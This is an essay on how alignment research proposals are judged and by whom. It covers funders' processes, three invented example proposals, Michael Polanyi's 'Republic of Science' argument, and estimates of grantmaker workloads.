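# Who is competent to judge alignment research proposals, and how few people do it

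## What a funder has to judge in an alignment research proposal

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Developers train a large model on examples and rewards rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so good behaviour during training doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) described the main worry as misalignment, meaning that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds work on the same worry, splits it into two problems in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

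People from many disciplines work on these problems. AISI's first 60 grants went to projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, and another by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Such groups usually follow a research agenda, which is a connected set of problems and methods, and a reason to think that solving those problems would help.

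The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a private philanthropy called Open Philanthropy until recently. Its technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a MATS notice for a research fellowship. Government institutes such as AISI run public funding rounds, and pooled funds such as the ARM Fund collect donations and have a group of managers decide together how to spend them. Companies also contribute, and AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers of its grant programme.

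In a philanthropy, program officers, also called grantmakers, do most of the judging. They are employees who investigate proposals and recommend grants, and there are few of them. A technical adviser is a researcher whom the funder consults repeatedly but who does not make the decision. A peer reviewer assesses a particular proposal or paper, alone or on a panel.

### Three invented proposals

The three proposals that follow are made up, but the research questions behind them are real.

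Two postdoctoral researchers ask for $200,000 to study false answers from a language model. They would train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to flag answers that contradict information the model can be shown to have. Then they would train the model further to defeat the probe and measure how much of the probe's accuracy remains. The project is interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model.

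A mathematician asks for a year's salary to prove a theorem in learning theory, the mathematical study of how training works and when it fails. Companies often train a finished model further on new data (fine-tuning), and this can wear away its safety training. The mathematician wants to prove an upper bound on the rate of this forgetting. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists whether this is possible as a question without known prior work.

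Two economists want to extend a result about contracts. Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who does not know everything a worker might do can do best with a linear contract, which pays a fixed share of output. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that his result assumes the worker cannot take any action, such as sabotage, that would severely harm the employer. That assumption is in doubt when the worker is an AI system, so the economists propose to drop it and look for the best contract.

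### From submission to payment

Suppose the two postdocs had answered Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, for which it planned to spend roughly $40 million. They would have started with a 300-word expression of interest, to which staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Staff used this first step to decide which proposals to investigate fully. They could see whether the topic fit, but nobody could check an experimental design from so short a description.

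Open Philanthropy drew up a list of 21 research areas in consultation with its technical advisers. The list included using probes to monitor a model and the theoretical study of why training favours some solutions over others, under which the mathematician might just qualify. None of the areas covered contracts, so the economists would have had to rely on Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund some work outside the list, whereas AISI had written a section of its agenda for people like them. Open Philanthropy described its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", not as a ranking of what matters most. The evaluators' expertise had therefore affected applicants' chances before anyone read a proposal.

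If the postdocs pass triage, staff invite a full proposal with a research plan, a timeline and a budget, which a program officer then investigates. For a small grant, the documents and a short video call are probably enough; a larger one involves more discussion of the officer's doubts. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* puts a typical investigation at one to three months, with around 20 hours of the applicant's time, and a complex one at four to six months. Outside researchers may also see the proposal. In a separate field-building programme, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would by default share their applications with its staff and selected external advisers.

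Most of Coefficient Giving's grants begin with an investigator finding a promising person or organisation, not with an application. The investigator has a first conversation and often consults senior colleagues before asking for details. In active grantmaking, the officer goes further, finding a gap in the field and recruiting people to fill it.

The officer writes up the case and submits it to a manager and senior leadership, who often decide in one or two weeks. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Helen Toner, who managed Open Philanthropy's grant process in its early years, described a 2017 rule that governed how far senior staff examined the science. They had to understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% without meeting either condition,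 subject to some basic checks. Up to half of a portfolio could therefore rest on the officer's own judgement. Coefficient Giving still gives certain senior program staff a small pool for discretionary grants.

In the last stage, payment, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and formally decides. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving has conditionally approved have been paid, so the scientific judgement is over by this stage. In 2024 the median wait at this stage ranged from 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits to 76 days for universities outside the United States.

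Other funders give the decision to different people. In AISI's *How to apply*, a research sponsor helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposals, and AISI paid monthly in arrears. AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3.

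### Five questions in one decision

A score of 2.7 compresses a good deal. Whoever gives it has answered, or skipped, five questions:

1. Is the proposal technically sound? That is, would the method give the kind of result the applicants expect?
2. Can this team do it, with this money and in this time?
3. Is it valuable within its field?
4. Would success reduce the risks from advanced AI?
5. Is it a better use of the money than a proposal from another field?

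A funder has to judge a proposal's scientific merit and, separately, its relevance. Scientific merit is the worth of the work by the standards of its science, and it includes soundness and value within the field. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi divided it into plausibility, scientific value and originality. Relevance is whether the research would reduce risks from advanced AI if it succeeded.

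Funders use different criteria. AISI assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether the work has usable outputs) and the team with its resources. None of these covers the comparison between fields, which somebody still has to make when the good proposals cost more than the budget. The ARM Fund's scale goes below zero because its managers worry about grants that do harm, above all by speeding up AI progress and so shortening the time left to prepare. A proposal can therefore be excellent science and still deserve a negative score.

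The table sets out who could answer each question for the three invented proposals, going by what a person would need to know.

| Question | Probe for false answers | Bound on forgetting | Contracts with possible sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it technically sound? | An interpretability researcher; some program officers used to be one | A learning theorist willing to work through the proof sketch | A contract theorist |
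| Can this team do it? | Former supervisors and co-authors; perhaps a program officer after a call | Mathematicians who know the applicant's earlier proofs | Economists for the theory; a machine-learning researcher for whether the pair understand training |
| Is it valuable within its field? | Interpretability researchers | Learning theorists | Economic theorists |
| Would success reduce risk? | Someone who knows how AI companies monitor models and how the monitoring could fail | Someone who knows both the theorem's assumptions and how companies fine-tune | An alignment researcher with enough economics to see whether a trained model resembles the worker in the contract |
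| Is it a better use of money than the other two? | A program officer or mixed panel, with advice from all three fields | The same | The same |

### Why competence on one question does not carry over

The mathematician's proposal shows how far apart the answers can lie. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the model breaks a safety rule on a random request after *t* steps of fine-tuning. Suppose that each step moves the model's parameters by a distance of at most *ηG*, where *η* is the learning rate and *G* the size of the largest gradient, and that this probability changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. After *t* steps the parameters have moved by at most *ηGt*, so

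*p*ₜ ≤ *p*₀ + *LGηt*.

A good undergraduate could check the two-line proof, but a learning theorist would also see that the result is nearly worthless. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound rules nothing out once *LGηt* reaches 1 − *p*₀. In a network with billions of parameters, *L* may be so large that this happens within a few steps. A better theorem would use some property of the new data, such as its similarity to the original safety training data, to keep the bound informative for a realistic number of steps.

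Learning theorists might well admire that second theorem. Whether it would reduce risk depends on things they have no particular reason to know, such as whether its assumptions hold for the models companies release, and whether someone trying to remove the safety training would use the kind of data the theorem covers.

Judging the team depends more on knowing the people than on analysis. Toner wrote that when a person or organisation is strong enough, Open Philanthropy does not want to worry too much about whether the idea looks strong. An officer who cannot follow the proof sketch could fund the mathematician on that basis. But a mathematician's reputation depends largely on what other mathematicians think, so the officer would still be relying on expert judgement.

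The gap between merit and relevance is an old problem in science policy. The physicist Alvin Weinberg separated internal criteria, which concern how well scientists do their science, from external criteria, which concern why anyone should pursue it. *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a set of notes on his articles, quotes him applying both to high-energy physics in the 1960s. He thought the field's researchers were the best and knew how to do what they wanted to do, but that its bearing on human welfare and technology was "essentially nil". Particle physicists were the right people to confirm his opinion of the researchers, but their expertise didn't give them the same authority on the field's value to welfare and technology.

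It is less clear who does have that authority. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has reviewers assess proposals for both "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", a division that the National Science Board (2025) recommended keeping. Holbrook and Frodeman's *Peer review and the ex ante assessment of societal impacts* reports that the NSF asked reviewers to comment only on what they felt competent to judge, and that reviewers and applicants tended to dwell on merit and leave out impacts. The European Commission's criteria for its 1998–2002 research programme called for "strategic" experts as well as scientific ones, but the strategic experts proved hard to identify. Mathematica's *A review of funder instructions and grant reviewer practices* found that reviewers seem to examine both the potential discovery and the plan when judging merit, but when judging broader impacts they seem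 to focus more on outcomes than on how those outcomes would come about. That habit would be a problem in alignment, where the doubtful part of a proposal is often the path from a research result to a safer system.

Holbrook and Frodeman reject the idea that impact is harder to judge than merit, and see little evidence that peer review does any worse at it. However, their research dealt mainly with procedures, and they say that checking reviewers' predictions against results would take a study orders of magnitude larger. The missing evidence may therefore only mean that nobody has measured either ability well. They also quote a jibe from Bozeman and Boardman, who asked why a geneticist of grasses should be a better judge of social good than the person who mows the grass. This applies only partly to alignment, where relevance is narrower than social good and depends on technical claims about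 how AI systems will behave. An alignment researcher probably does know more about those claims than a layman, but expertise is harder to demonstrate for the claims that concern systems nobody has built yet.

No one is a natural expert in comparing fields. Weinberg (1964), in *Criteria for scientific choice*, called the fields among which governments must choose "often incommensurable" and proposed grading them all on one set of criteria. Molecular biology and nuclear energy both did very well, and Weinberg worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of reactor research. His grades may have been fair, but an outsider could not easily tell how much his workplace had influenced them. A program officer who used to do interpretability research is in a similar position with the three proposals above, because they know one kind of work first-hand and the other two only from what others report.

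Weinberg also thought that applied research should compete for money with non-scientific ways of reaching the same end, not with unrelated science. On that view, the probe experiment also competes with work outside research on AI models, such as AI governance, for which Open Philanthropy ran a separate call. Neither an interpretability researcher nor a contract theorist is especially qualified to make that comparison.

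## Polanyi's argument that scientists must judge scientific merit

Polanyi believed that scientists as a body can compare discoveries in fields as different as astronomy and medicine, even though no single scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of science. He explained how in *The Republic of Science* (1962), an essay in *Minerva*. Polanyi himself had changed fields more than once. He qualified as a physician in Hungary, turned to physical chemistry and joined a research institute in Berlin in 1920 (*An Example of the Good Life*, London Review of Books). He later held chairs at Manchester, first in chemistry and then in social studies (timeline in Bunsenmagazin, 2016).

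The essay came late in a British dispute over planned science. In 1938 the British Association for the Advancement of Science founded a division to give research social guidance. In 1943 the Association of Scientific Workers, led in part by the Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal, held a conference that declared an end to research for its own sake. Polanyi, who had seen the Soviet state impose Trofim Lysenko's false theories on genetics, was active in the rival Society for Freedom in Science, as Fehér recounts in *Science and Liberalism*.

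### The jigsaw puzzle and mutual adjustment

Polanyi starts with work that needs no coordination. People shell as many peas apart as together, and a chess team wins as many games if its members never meet. But isolated scientists could work only for a while on known problems before these ran out, and without news of other people's results, no worthwhile new ones would arise. He had made the same comparison in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), writing that science conducted like pea-shelling "could make no progress".

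He then asks how a group could finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among the helpers fails, because few pieces in any one share fit together. If every helper gets a complete copy, the group does little better than one good helper working alone. The fastest way is to have everyone work on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever a piece goes in, each helper looks for the next step it makes possible. A director would only slow them down, since the group could then achieve no more than the director could alone.

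Polanyi calls this coordination by mutual adjustment. Nobody knows the final picture, so the group can only advance step by step, and it does best if the person most competent to take each step also decides on it. Scientists should likewise choose their own problems, picking ones that are neither too easy, which would waste some of their ability, nor too hard, which would waste all of it.

Polanyi's model is partly economic. The Polanyi Society (2024) notes that he devoted much energy to economics education in the late 1930s and early 1940s, and made a film. In the model, scientists adjust to one another's published results as producers in a market adjust to prices, though Polanyi thought that professional standards, not money, motivate scientists.

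The puzzle is a poor model of science in one respect, because anyone at the table can see whether a piece fits, but a scientist who reads a surprising result often can't tell whether it is right or whether it matters. Scientists therefore need a way to decide which results to build on.

### Plausibility, scientific value and originality

Polanyi's answer is that scientists share standards of merit, which he sorts under three headings.

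**Plausibility.** Scientists reject not only cranks and frauds but also careful work whose conclusions conflict with what they already believe. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring up to a hundred electron volts of energy to a metal wire they struck. If true, Polanyi thought, this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, yet none of them believed the result or thought the work worth repeating, and they seem to have missed nothing by ignoring it.

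**Scientific value** consists of accuracy, systematic importance (roughly, how much the result matters to wider theory) and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In Polanyi's view, physics studies dull things but has great accuracy and broad theories, whereas biology is less accurate but studies living beings, which are more interesting. This trade-off lets him compare a physics paper with a biology paper, though he doesn't say how much accuracy is worth how much interest.

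Polanyi measures **originality** by how much a discovery should surprise scientists, much as the test in patent law is how much an invention would surprise people who know the field. He distinguishes it from importance. He says the discovery of Neptune was daring and ingenious but had no great systematic importance.

The mathematician's two-line bound on forgetting would pass on plausibility but do badly on value and originality.

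Plausibility and value favour work that fits accepted beliefs, while originality favours work that upsets them. Polanyi thinks science needs this tension. Scientists enforce the accepted view in general so that people trained in it can overturn parts of it. Max Planck discovered quantum theory in 1900. It took eleven years to win final acceptance, but thirty years after that Planck's standing was approaching Newton's.

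Polanyi deliberately left usefulness off the list. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb had exploded. Polanyi concluded that nobody can direct science towards practical benefits: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." But if the story shows that outsiders cannot predict the uses of research, it shows the same about scientists, because Polanyi was an eminent chemist and had failed to foresee a use for a theory that was forty years old. His criteria roughly match Weinberg's internal criteria, and none of them correspond to Weinberg's external ones.

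### Overlapping neighbourhoods

This leaves the problem of who applies the standards, since each scientist can judge so little. Polanyi answers that scientists can usually also judge the fields next to their own. Specialists in those fields can in turn judge the fields next to theirs, so chains and networks of what he calls overlapping neighbourhoods cover all of science.

Take five fields in a row, A to E, and suppose that scientists can judge work in their own field and in the adjoining ones, and nothing else. Those in A can judge A and B, those in C can judge B, C and D, and those in E can judge D and E. Now scientists in E give a new result 8 out of 10. A scientist in A cannot follow the paper and has no idea whether people in E are strict or lenient markers. Their neighbours do know, because neighbours can mark the same work and compare. Suppose each field is consistent in its strictness:

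| Who compares marks | What they find | Worth of the result in E |
|---|---|---|
| E alone | | 8 by E's standard |
| D with E | D marks one point lower than E | 7 by D's standard |
| C with D | C marks the same as D | 7 by C's standard |
| B with C | B marks one point lower than C | 6 by B's standard |
| A with B | A marks the same as B | 6 by A's standard |

The scientist in A can now treat the result as about as good as a 6 in A, without having understood any of it. In Polanyi's words, each scientist endorses the opinions of the others "at second hand". He also thinks that neighbours come to agree where they judge the same work, so the differences in the table should shrink until a 7 means the same in every field.

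Without C, scientists in B and D no longer have a field in common. Those in D and E can still judge each other's work as well as before, and so can those in A and B, but nobody can say whether an 8 in E is better than a 6 in A. If standards in D and E slipped by three points together, scientists in D would still confirm E's marks, and nobody in A or B would notice. A scientist in A might still believe the 8 because it came from scientists, but would be trusting their credentials without any comparison of standards.

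In real science each field has several neighbours, so a comparison can often go round a gap that would break a single row of fields. But errors still build up along a long chain. If each comparison between neighbours has an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, the error after *n* comparisons has standard deviation *σ*√*n*. With half a point of error at each of the four steps from E to A, the final mark of 6 has an error of about one point. The comparisons would not reveal a prejudice that all five fields share.

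Polanyi did not measure how well neighbours agree. In his earlier lectures, *Science, Faith and Society* (1946), which Shils quotes in *On the Tradition of Intellectuals*, he called the consensus in modern science remarkable and pointed out that scientists go on agreeing "on most points of science" although each follows their own judgement. That is true of established results, but a funder needs scientists to agree about the value of work that nobody has done yet, which is a different matter.

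According to Hartl's *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Polanyi argued in *The Logic of Liberty* that without shared standards, nobody could compare discoveries in botany with those in theoretical physics. He also argued that science would lose its authority with the public if it broke up into rival schools of thought.

### The rule for grants

Polanyi's rule for grants, which follows from the shared standards, is that funders should move money from fields where it yields little scientific merit to the "growing points of science", where more money would produce better work. Similarly, he argues, if journals in one field accepted much weaker papers than journals in another, scientists would be putting too much effort into the first field.

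Suppose that, on a common scale, the weakest funded project in field D scores 5 and the best unfunded project in field E scores 7. Moving one grant from D to E replaces a 5 with a 7, and the funder should keep moving grants until the gap closes. This works only if the fields share a scale. In the table above, E's marks are two points higher than A's. A funder who took the marks at face value and funded everything scoring 7 or more would support work in E that is worth 5 by A's standard and reject work in A that scores 6.

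Polanyi doesn't mind whether the money for science is public or private, or whether a few sources distribute it or many, so long as each grant follows scientific opinion and favours the most promising scientists and subjects. Fehér shows that in *The Logic of Liberty*, Polanyi compared the state that pays for science to a king who appoints and pays the judges but remains under the law. In a footnote to the 1962 essay, Polanyi suggested that overlapping competences might also settle the rival claims of thousands of government departments, since those claims have no market price either.

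### The Royal Society's lists of neglected subjects

Polanyi's main evidence against central planning is an episode he took part in. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised the British government on funding universities, sent the Royal Society a memorandum on "the balanced development of science", signed by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist. The concern was that universities were filling posts according to fashion, and that nobody was making sure that "rare" subjects, which only a few places needed to study, were studied somewhere. The Society's committees for the various sciences were to list the neglected subjects and update the lists from time to time.

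Polanyi wrote to one of the Society's secretaries to object. He argued that a university did best to appoint the most eminent person it could attract, whatever their specialism. Over thirty years Manchester had given its chair of physics to Arthur Schuster, Ernest Rutherford, W. L. Bragg and Patrick Blackett, who worked on spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, all rare subjects at the time. He thought Manchester would have been wrong to pass over any of them for a weaker candidate in a neglected subject.

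The committees met anyway, and Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry, which he found vague and trivial. Darwin called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". The exercise ended after a year with a circular to the universities that listed seven new schools of research as especially important. The circular seems to have had almost no effect. The chemists had recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever mentioned this to Polanyi, the professor of physical chemistry there.

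Polanyi's referee's report on two papers (1946), which he wrote for the Royal Society's chemistry committee in the same year, concerns work on how vapours stick to the surface of mercury. He judged both papers to be of great merit and recommended publishing them. The subject was close to his own early research, and a one-page form was enough. But he and his colleagues on the committee could not answer the question of what British chemistry as a whole was neglecting.

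Polanyi treated the episode as proof of an impossibility, like the impossibilities on which physicists base their major principles. One case, reported by a man who had opposed the plan from the start, is too little evidence for that conclusion. The universities ignored the lists, so nobody found out whether following them would have helped. Scientists wrote the lists, so their failure is no evidence that outsiders judge worse than scientists do. It is some evidence against surveying a whole science for gaps, which is also how active grantmaking begins.

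### Why outsiders cannot take over

Polanyi bases that claim on how people learn to judge. He argues that the methods of science "cannot be explicitly formulated", so they can pass only from master to apprentice, as an art does. If someone could write them all down, a civil servant could use them to judge proposals.

Polanyi had argued in *Science, Faith and Society* that a scientist must decide how much weight the evidence deserves, however careful the measurements, and that this decision leaves "a residue of personal judgment" which rules do not cover. A student learns this judgment by working beside a master and seeing how the master chooses problems, selects a technique, reacts to unexpected difficulties and talks about other people's work. The student must take a good deal on authority at first, but relies on it less as their own judgment matures. In the later essay *Logic of Tacit Inference*,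 Polanyi compared discovery to perception, arguing that scientists recognise a pattern in nature somewhat as people recognise a shape, and cannot fully state what they have found.

Shils extends the argument to choosing problems and assessing people, which funders do all the time. He thinks that both require the same unwritten skill, and that nobody can validly score intellectual work with numbers. Citation counts are useful only to support an assessment that someone has already made by other means.

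Fehér quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who read Polanyi as saying that outsiders have no way to judge science at all. If nobody can learn scientific judgement from a manual, then an official who has only a manual doesn't have it, but Feyerabend's conclusion also requires that doing research be the only way to learn it. Polanyi's apprentice learns partly by watching and listening, and a persistent outsider can do that too, which is the idea behind interactional expertise. The argument also doesn't imply that a scientist who moves from the laboratory to a funder's office immediately loses the skill, although their knowledge of the field will presumably go out of date.

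### When scientific opinion is wrong

Polanyi admits that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and may then discourage original work or suppress it for a time. This happened to the theory he proposed as a young chemist to explain adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He had to defend it in Berlin before leading experts, including Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber, but they were not persuaded. Fritz London's later theory of the forces between molecules vindicated him, according to Bunsenmagazin. "I did not complain about this mistaken exercise of authority," Polanyi wrote in *The growth of science in society* (1967), in a passage that Hartl quotes.

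In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963), Polanyi called the authority of scientific opinion indispensable but described its dangers as "an unceasing menace to scientific progress".

In both Lord Rayleigh's case and Polanyi's own, experts dismissed a result because it conflicted with what they believed about nature. They were right to dismiss Rayleigh's result on hydrogen atoms and wrong to dismiss Polanyi's on adsorption, and at the time they had no obvious way to tell which kind of case they faced. A funder who relies on experts to judge plausibility will therefore sometimes reject good work for the same reasons it rejects bad work.

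Polanyi accepts the risk because he thinks only the discipline of scientific opinion keeps out "cranks and dabblers". Where no sound scientific opinion exists, he says, research stagnates, people build reputations on commonplace results or empty boasts, and politics and business interfere with appointments and grants. He names no country and gives no figures to support this. His claim that suppression lasts only "for a time" is hard to test, because the cases historians know about are mostly those in which scientists later changed their minds. Hartl objects that Polanyi shows free science to be better than totalitarian science but not that it is the best possible arrangement.

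### What Polanyi does and does not claim

People who summarise Polanyi as holding that only practising scientists can judge science make his view sound both broader and narrower than it is.

The claim that scientists must judge scientific merit is too broad, because a scientist's competence does not extend to every field. An astronomer has no first-hand competence in medicine and has to rely on other people to judge a medical proposal, just as a layman does. The astronomer is better off only because astronomers belong to a network in which scientists in neighbouring fields keep checking one another's standards. Polanyi also accepts that distinguished scientists have more authority than junior ones, though he insists that authority holds "between scientists, not above them". Fehér finds this hard to reconcile with his jigsaw puzzle analogy, in which the helpers work as equals, while real science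 has a hierarchy of masters and apprentices of which Polanyi approves.

The summary is too narrow in another way. Polanyi allows people to rely on judgements they cannot make themselves, and he thinks science would be impossible if they didn't. His rule for grants concerns whose opinion decides where the money goes, so a private donor with no scientific training could satisfy it by following the right advice, though he doesn't say how the donor would recognise that advice. He regards the public as neither indifferent nor stupid, and he takes the wide interest in the astronomy of Fred Hoyle and Bernard Lovell as a sign that voters would support science for its own sake. But he gives them no part in deciding which science is good.

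Polanyi's claim is also limited to scientific merit. Hartl objects that complete freedom to choose problems would be dangerous, and cites psychological experiments such as Stanley Milgram's, in which volunteers believed they were giving other people electric shocks. Polanyi could accept that the public may forbid an experiment on moral grounds and still hold that only scientists can judge whether it would be good science. He would find it harder to accept Hartl's proposal for public control over which problems scientists study.

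Polanyi himself states the largest restriction on his argument, which is that it describes the growth of academic science. He sets aside the "vast amount" of work in industrial and government laboratories, where somebody outside the research has usually chosen its purpose. He also allows that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. In such cases the three criteria can still help to show whether the work is good science, but they cannot be used to choose between the tasks.

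## The workload of program officers

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had only three grantmakers in late 2025, according to its hiring notice *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. The notice lists $40 million in grants by the team for 2024 and a forecast of more than $130 million for 2025. The organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a final 2025 total of $157 million across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024.

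The 2025 total, divided among three people, comes to about $52 million and at least 67 grants each. The actual load was lighter if colleagues on other teams helped. Salaries don't explain why there were so few staff. The highest salary in the notice, about $287,000 for a senior program officer, is little more than half a percent of $52 million.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published the team's size since then. Its staff profiles *Matt MacDermott*, *Aidan Ewart* and *Erin Robertson* show that three more grantmakers joined between January and May 2026. With Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, the program officers whom MATS lists as mentors, the team has at least five grantmakers. Its program director, the economist Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, may also investigate grants, and its chief of staff, Ben Bateman, supports the others. MacDermott and Ewart presumably came from a hiring round before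 the late-2025 one, because Coefficient Giving planned to make that round's offers in February.

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, including grants for policy work. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team after two and a half years, spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He thought the number might reach 70 to 90 with programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles. He expected the group to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. Divided among 30 to 60 people, $1 billion is about $17 million to $33 million each.

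Other figures for how much money each grantmaker directs vary with who counts as a grantmaker. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a spring 2026 notice for its global catastrophic risk teams, gives an average of more than $10 million a year, though many grantmakers direct over $50 million in their first year. In late 2025, Open Philanthropy told applicants for its technical team to expect to direct tens of millions of dollars.

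The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, allows a rough comparison between funders, though its numbers are often best guesses from public information. The last two columns below divide grants made in 2025 by staff counted in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | AI safety staff | Average grant | Grants per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | 70 | $1.8 million | 3 |
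| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | 8 | $390,000 | 11 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | 2 | $370,000 | 14 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | 1 | $26,000 | 234 |

The first row must undercount grants, because Coefficient Giving's technical team alone made more than 200 and the bulletin counted only those on Coefficient Giving's public website. The row's staff count also includes many people who never investigate a grant. Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund leave most of the judging to people who are not employees. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who make their own decisions, so its single employee did not assess all 234 proposals alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary grantmakers.

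Funding has also grown faster than staff. Hazell estimates that Coefficient Giving's program staff for catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years. Its technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025 alone.

### How many proposals a team can investigate

A simple formula shows what these numbers mean for an applicant. Let *H* be the hours a team can spend on grants in a year, *N* the number of proposals it receives, *t* the hours of triage per proposal and *h* the hours per full investigation. The team can then carry out

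*K* = (*H* − *Nt*) / *h*

investigations. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that three officers each work 1,600 hours a year and spend two thirds of that time on grants. Hazell guessed that he spent the other third on things like advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring and making introductions. The three then have *H* = 3,200 hours between them. If 500 proposals arrive and triage takes an hour each, 2,700 hours are left, enough for 135 investigations of 20 hours.

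| Case | Hours left after triage | Investigations | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 proposals, 20 hours per investigation | 2,700 | 135 | 27% |
| 1,000 proposals | 2,200 | 110 | 11% |
| 500 proposals, one of which needs 100 hours | 2,700 | 131 | 26% |
| 500 proposals, ten of which need 100 hours each | 2,700 | 95 | 19% |
| 500 proposals, 10 hours per investigation | 2,700 | 270 | 54% |
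| 500 proposals and a fourth officer | 3,767 | 188 | 38% |

Doubling the number of proposals reduces the number the team can investigate by only 25, from 135 to 110, but it cuts a proposal's chance of being investigated from 27% to 11%. A hundred-hour study, about as long as Open Philanthropy once spent on a single research agenda, takes as much time as five ordinary investigations. The team could do one such study a year without much trouble, but ten would use more than a third of the time left after triage. Shortening investigations helps far more than hiring one person. To double its investigations from 135 to 270 without shortening them, the team would have to grow from three officers to between five and six.

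Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can use the real *N* in the formula, because Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the number of expressions of interest from its 2025 call for technical proposals. It described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was. In its later hiring notice, Coefficient Giving mentioned only "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year.

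The team made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the first row of the table has only 135 investigations, so at least one of the illustrative numbers is wrong for that year. If three people had 3,200 hours, they spent an average of less than 16 hours per grant, including the time for triage and rejected proposals. They may have worked longer hours or had help from colleagues. But the average investigation was probably short, and many of the grants must have been simple, such as money for computing.

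The formula counts investigations regardless of grant size. An officer who recommends one grant of $20 million instead of twenty grants of $1 million moves the same sum, possibly in a fraction of the time. Larger grants account for much of what Coefficient Giving did in 2026. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building together, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025. Most of the grants above $20 million that its catastrophic-risk teams have made date from 2026.

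Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations and its approval process. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Mendel and MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

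When a grant funds a whole organisation, the program officer mostly judges the organisation, and its leaders choose the projects. Nobody at Coefficient Giving has to decide whether a particular theorem is worth proving. Polanyi might have approved, since this leaves the choice of problem to people closer to the science. But it also makes each of the officer's judgements matter more, because misjudging one laboratory's leaders can do as much harm as misjudging dozens of projects.

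### What officers give up when time is short

Coefficient Giving said that more staff would let it investigate more of the promising proposals it receives "instead of having to aggressively triage". The triage criteria therefore have a large effect on which proposals get investigated. In Open Philanthropy's call for AI governance proposals, the first stage focused on whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, and on the applicant's track record and strategic judgement. Evaluators considered cost-effectiveness and the project's own risks mainly in the full review.

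Track record is an attractive criterion because it is quick to check. An officer can read a list of publications in ten minutes, whereas a proof sketch in learning theory might take a specialist a day. But the criterion favours people the officer already knows how to assess. Among the applicants in the three invented proposals, the interpretability postdocs would gain most from it. The economists may have an excellent record in economics and none in AI, and an officer with an hour to spend cannot easily tell how much their economics record makes up for their lack of AI work. Open Philanthropy would consider research applicants without a track record if the project was particularly promising and well defined, and suggested that named advisers with relevant expertise could help.

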